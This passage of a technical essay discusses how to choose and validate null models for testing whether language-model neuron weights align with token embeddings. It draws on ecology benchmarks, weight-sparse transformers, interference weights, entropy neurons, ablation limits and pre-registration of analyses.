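Ecologists have used artificial data to rank null models since Gotelli compared nine of them in 2000. In 2010, Ulrich and Gotelli extended the method to tables that record how many individuals of each species live at each site. They combined 14 null models with six statistics to make 84 tests, and used a fifteenth algorithm to create tables without any interaction between species. They selected the four tests that rejected the fewest of these tables, then ranked those four by how often they detected deliberately added patterns.

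Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, argue that the first step is circular. If the fifteenth algorithm, which generates the tables, were itself tested as a null model, it would do very well because it would reject exactly 5% of them. There is no reason to judge the other 14 algorithms by this one unless one trusts it, in which case the other 14 are unnecessary. A community can lack structure in many ways, and the benchmark favours null models that resemble the algorithm its designers picked.

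They also object to calling these rejections false positives. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and none of the 14 null models generated the tables. Because the benchmark favored tests that rarely rejected these models, it favored tests with low power.

The same objection applies to the mock layers above. Sign flips get a perfect 5% because the mock neurons have random signs. If each coordinate of the mock neurons were instead drawn independently from the values in a real layer, shuffling each coordinate across neurons would do best. Whether a rejection is an error also depends on the claim. If a layer beats random rotation only because it leans towards the mean embedding, the rejection is a false alarm only for claims about individual tokens.

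Molina and Stone conclude that one cannot choose a null model by a simple benchmark. They recommend choosing it from knowledge of the system, then choosing the statistic with the most power against a plausible alternative. They also recommend robustness tests, in which one gradually breaks an assumption and tracks the rate of false positives. For random rotation with uncentred embeddings, one could gradually increase how much mock neurons lean towards the mean embedding. With the embeddings of the table's second row, about half of the mock neurons would pass if only 0.25% of their squared length lay along the mean embedding, and nearly all would pass at 1%. A researcher can then measure the lean of a real layer to judge whether the test is safe to use.

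Brain researchers test null models this way. Neighbouring parts of the brain have similar properties, so two unrelated brain maps can correlate strongly by chance. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) note that on very smooth maps, two common kinds of null model give 2 to 10 times as many false positives as they should. Their method splits a map into patterns, groups patterns of similar scale and rotates each group at random. They report that it gives the expected rate of false positives over a wide range of smoothness. Rotating neurons within groups of principal components is much the same operation, but it would need its own test on mock layers.

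### Models with known weights

Mock layers contain only the complications that their designers thought of. A more realistic test uses a complete model whose workings researchers already know.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles short human-written programs into transformer weights. It describes tests on such models as a minimum bar rather than full validation, because anyone is unlikely to compile a complete language model. Compiled weights probably also lack the anisotropy that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) uses models closer to ordinary ones: 85 transformers trained to follow compiled ones, plus one trained to follow a circuit found in GPT-2. But its known parts are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't specify which neuron should match which token.

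Weight-sparse transformers contain single neurons whose connections are known. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, including in the token embeddings. One model uses a small circuit to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the circuit is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The model still did the task when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit. A sensible test of alignment should therefore flag these two neurons, and anyone can check whether it does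 using the published weights.

Testing for alignment in a model with sparse weights requires a null model that accounts for the sparsity. Suppose every neuron and token vector has four non-zero entries of equal size among 2,048 coordinates. If two vectors share exactly one non-zero position, their cosine is 0.25 or −0.25, more than 11 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null. Yet about one in 130 random pairs shares a position by chance. Shuffling the entries within each neuron accounts for this, but drawing random directions doesn't. A null model that works well for a sparse model may therefore work badly for a dense one, and vice versa.

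One can also know the connections without knowing what they do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set individual MLP weights to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. For each weight, a language model proposed 100 short rules for where it matters, and the researchers kept the best one. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

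| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rules | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, nearly all of the apparent findings came from choosing the best of 100 rules, even though each rule had passed a causal test. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models also had no reliable rule, though some may follow rules that a short program about neighbouring tokens can't express.

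### Large weights that don't help

A strong connection in the weights may be useless to the model. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, so some pairs have large dot products. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting weights interference weights. They trained small networks to imitate a known set of connections, for example between 128 features represented in 16 dimensions. Useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. When they trained a simpler network twice, the useful weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. An alignment that recurs when the model is retrained with a new random seed is therefore less likely to be interference.

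Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer trained on text in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. Across all the connections from "IN", a connection's size was only weakly related to whether it improved predictions. By contrast, for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were among the most helpful.

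A null model might have flagged the case of "IN", whose largest connection is about three times the median size. The largest of 4,096 scores from a random direction would usually be more than five times the median. But even an unusually large connection in the same language model could have no effect if its two ends are never active together, and we can only find that out by running the model.

### Neurons that matter without matching a token

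Conversely, a neuron can be important even if its output weights match no token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer whose output weight vectors have large norms but which barely affect the relative scores of tokens. They call these neurons entropy neurons because the neurons change the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over tokens.

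The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small responds very weakly to about 12 of the 768 directions in the residual stream. A random vector would have 1.6% of its squared length in these directions, while entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. Their output lengthens the residual stream without directly changing the token scores, but the final LayerNorm then divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks every score. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the size of the stream, the scores fall to 2 and 1 and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The model is less confident, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

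To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's error, once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect. One of them, neuron 2378, makes the model's predictions less confident on repetitive text. When they capped its activation on such text, entropy fell by up to 70%.

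A one-sided test for close tokens would give these neurons p-values near 1, since they are farther from every token than a random direction. A two-sided test would show that they are unusual. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons also affect predictions without singling out a token, and a test whose null model preserves the frequency component would miss them.

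Later work supports the explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing three entropy neurons at their average values increased the error before the removal but had no effect afterwards. Fine-tuning without removing LayerNorm also weakened the neurons, but didn't disable them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training.

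However, writing to these weak directions doesn't guarantee an effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that a sparse autoencoder found in these directions. Removing some of them changed the entropy far more than removing random features did, but removing others had almost no effect.

Normalisation also makes the vocabulary projection less accurate for components that do favour particular tokens. Baroni and colleagues compared the direct effect of GPT-2 small's attention heads on the correct token's score with the usual estimate, which holds LayerNorm's divisor constant. The estimate's average error was 49% of the average effect, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

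### What ablation and activation tests can miss

A null model for weights tests whether a neuron's weights match a token embedding more closely than expected by chance. Activations show when the neuron fires, and ablation shows whether the model's output depends on it. The case for the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large is convincing because all three kinds of evidence support it.

Recording activations can miss a neuron's function if the sample of text is too narrow. For example, a neuron that matches a Finnish word may never fire on English text. Activations can also suggest a function that doesn't exist. A neuron may fire whenever "cat" appears even if no later layer uses its output.

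Ablation can miss a neuron that has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output because the other still copies the input, so someone who ablated only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both reveals the redundancy, as does setting A to 1 when the input is 0, which changes the output. In a large network, researchers usually don't know which units back each other up, so a null result from ablating a neuron is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

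The replacement value matters too. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average has no effect if the activation never varies, even if the model depends on that constant. Setting the activation to zero would reveal the dependence, but may also push the model into a state that never occurs on real text.

A large effect from ablation doesn't show that the match with a token is responsible. A neuron with a cosine of 0.13 with "cat" has only 1.7% of its squared output length in that direction, so the effect could come from the other 98.3%. A more specific test removes only the part along "cat" from the output weights,

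w − (w · e) e,

and compares the result with removing an equally long part in random directions. ROTATE's ablations of single channels follow a similar idea. If the score of "cat" changes only through this direct path, the size of the change follows from the weights and activations and adds little new evidence. The informative result is whether the model's predictions get worse on texts where "cat" is the right answer.

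### Fixing the test in advance

Researchers can choose among several statistics, null models, thresholds and ways of preparing the weights. If they try ten independent tests at the 5% level and report the best, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real analyses of the same layer overlap, so the chance is lower, but nobody can correct for it without knowing which analyses the researchers tried.

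Writing down the statistic, null model and threshold beforehand prevents this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends registering analyses in advance, as psychologists began to do after many of their findings failed to replicate. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Exploration and testing are easy to separate with language models, because a researcher can explore one model freely, calibrate the test on mock layers, and then apply it once to a model trained with a different seed. Applying it to other layers of the same model is a weaker check, because those layers share the same token embeddings, including any hub tokens or embeddings of unusual length.

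A null model fixed in advance can still be the wrong one, so it is often worth registering several. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* repeats its analyses of human brains with three null models and gives priority to one that tends to be more conservative. If the researcher claims alignment only when the test against every null model is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is at most 5% as long as at least one of the null models is correct, with no further correction for the number of null models. This requirement reduces power, because the combined test can't detect more than the least sensitive of the individual tests.

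When the null models disagree, knowing which ones a layer beats is more useful than a single overall result. If a layer easily beats random rotation with the original embeddings but not with centred ones, the lean towards the mean embedding probably explains the difference. If it beats rotation with centred embeddings but not sign flips, the neurons may share large components with the embeddings for reasons unrelated to individual tokens, or the sign flips may have preserved the alignment itself. Planting alignment in those same components shows how often sign flips would miss it.
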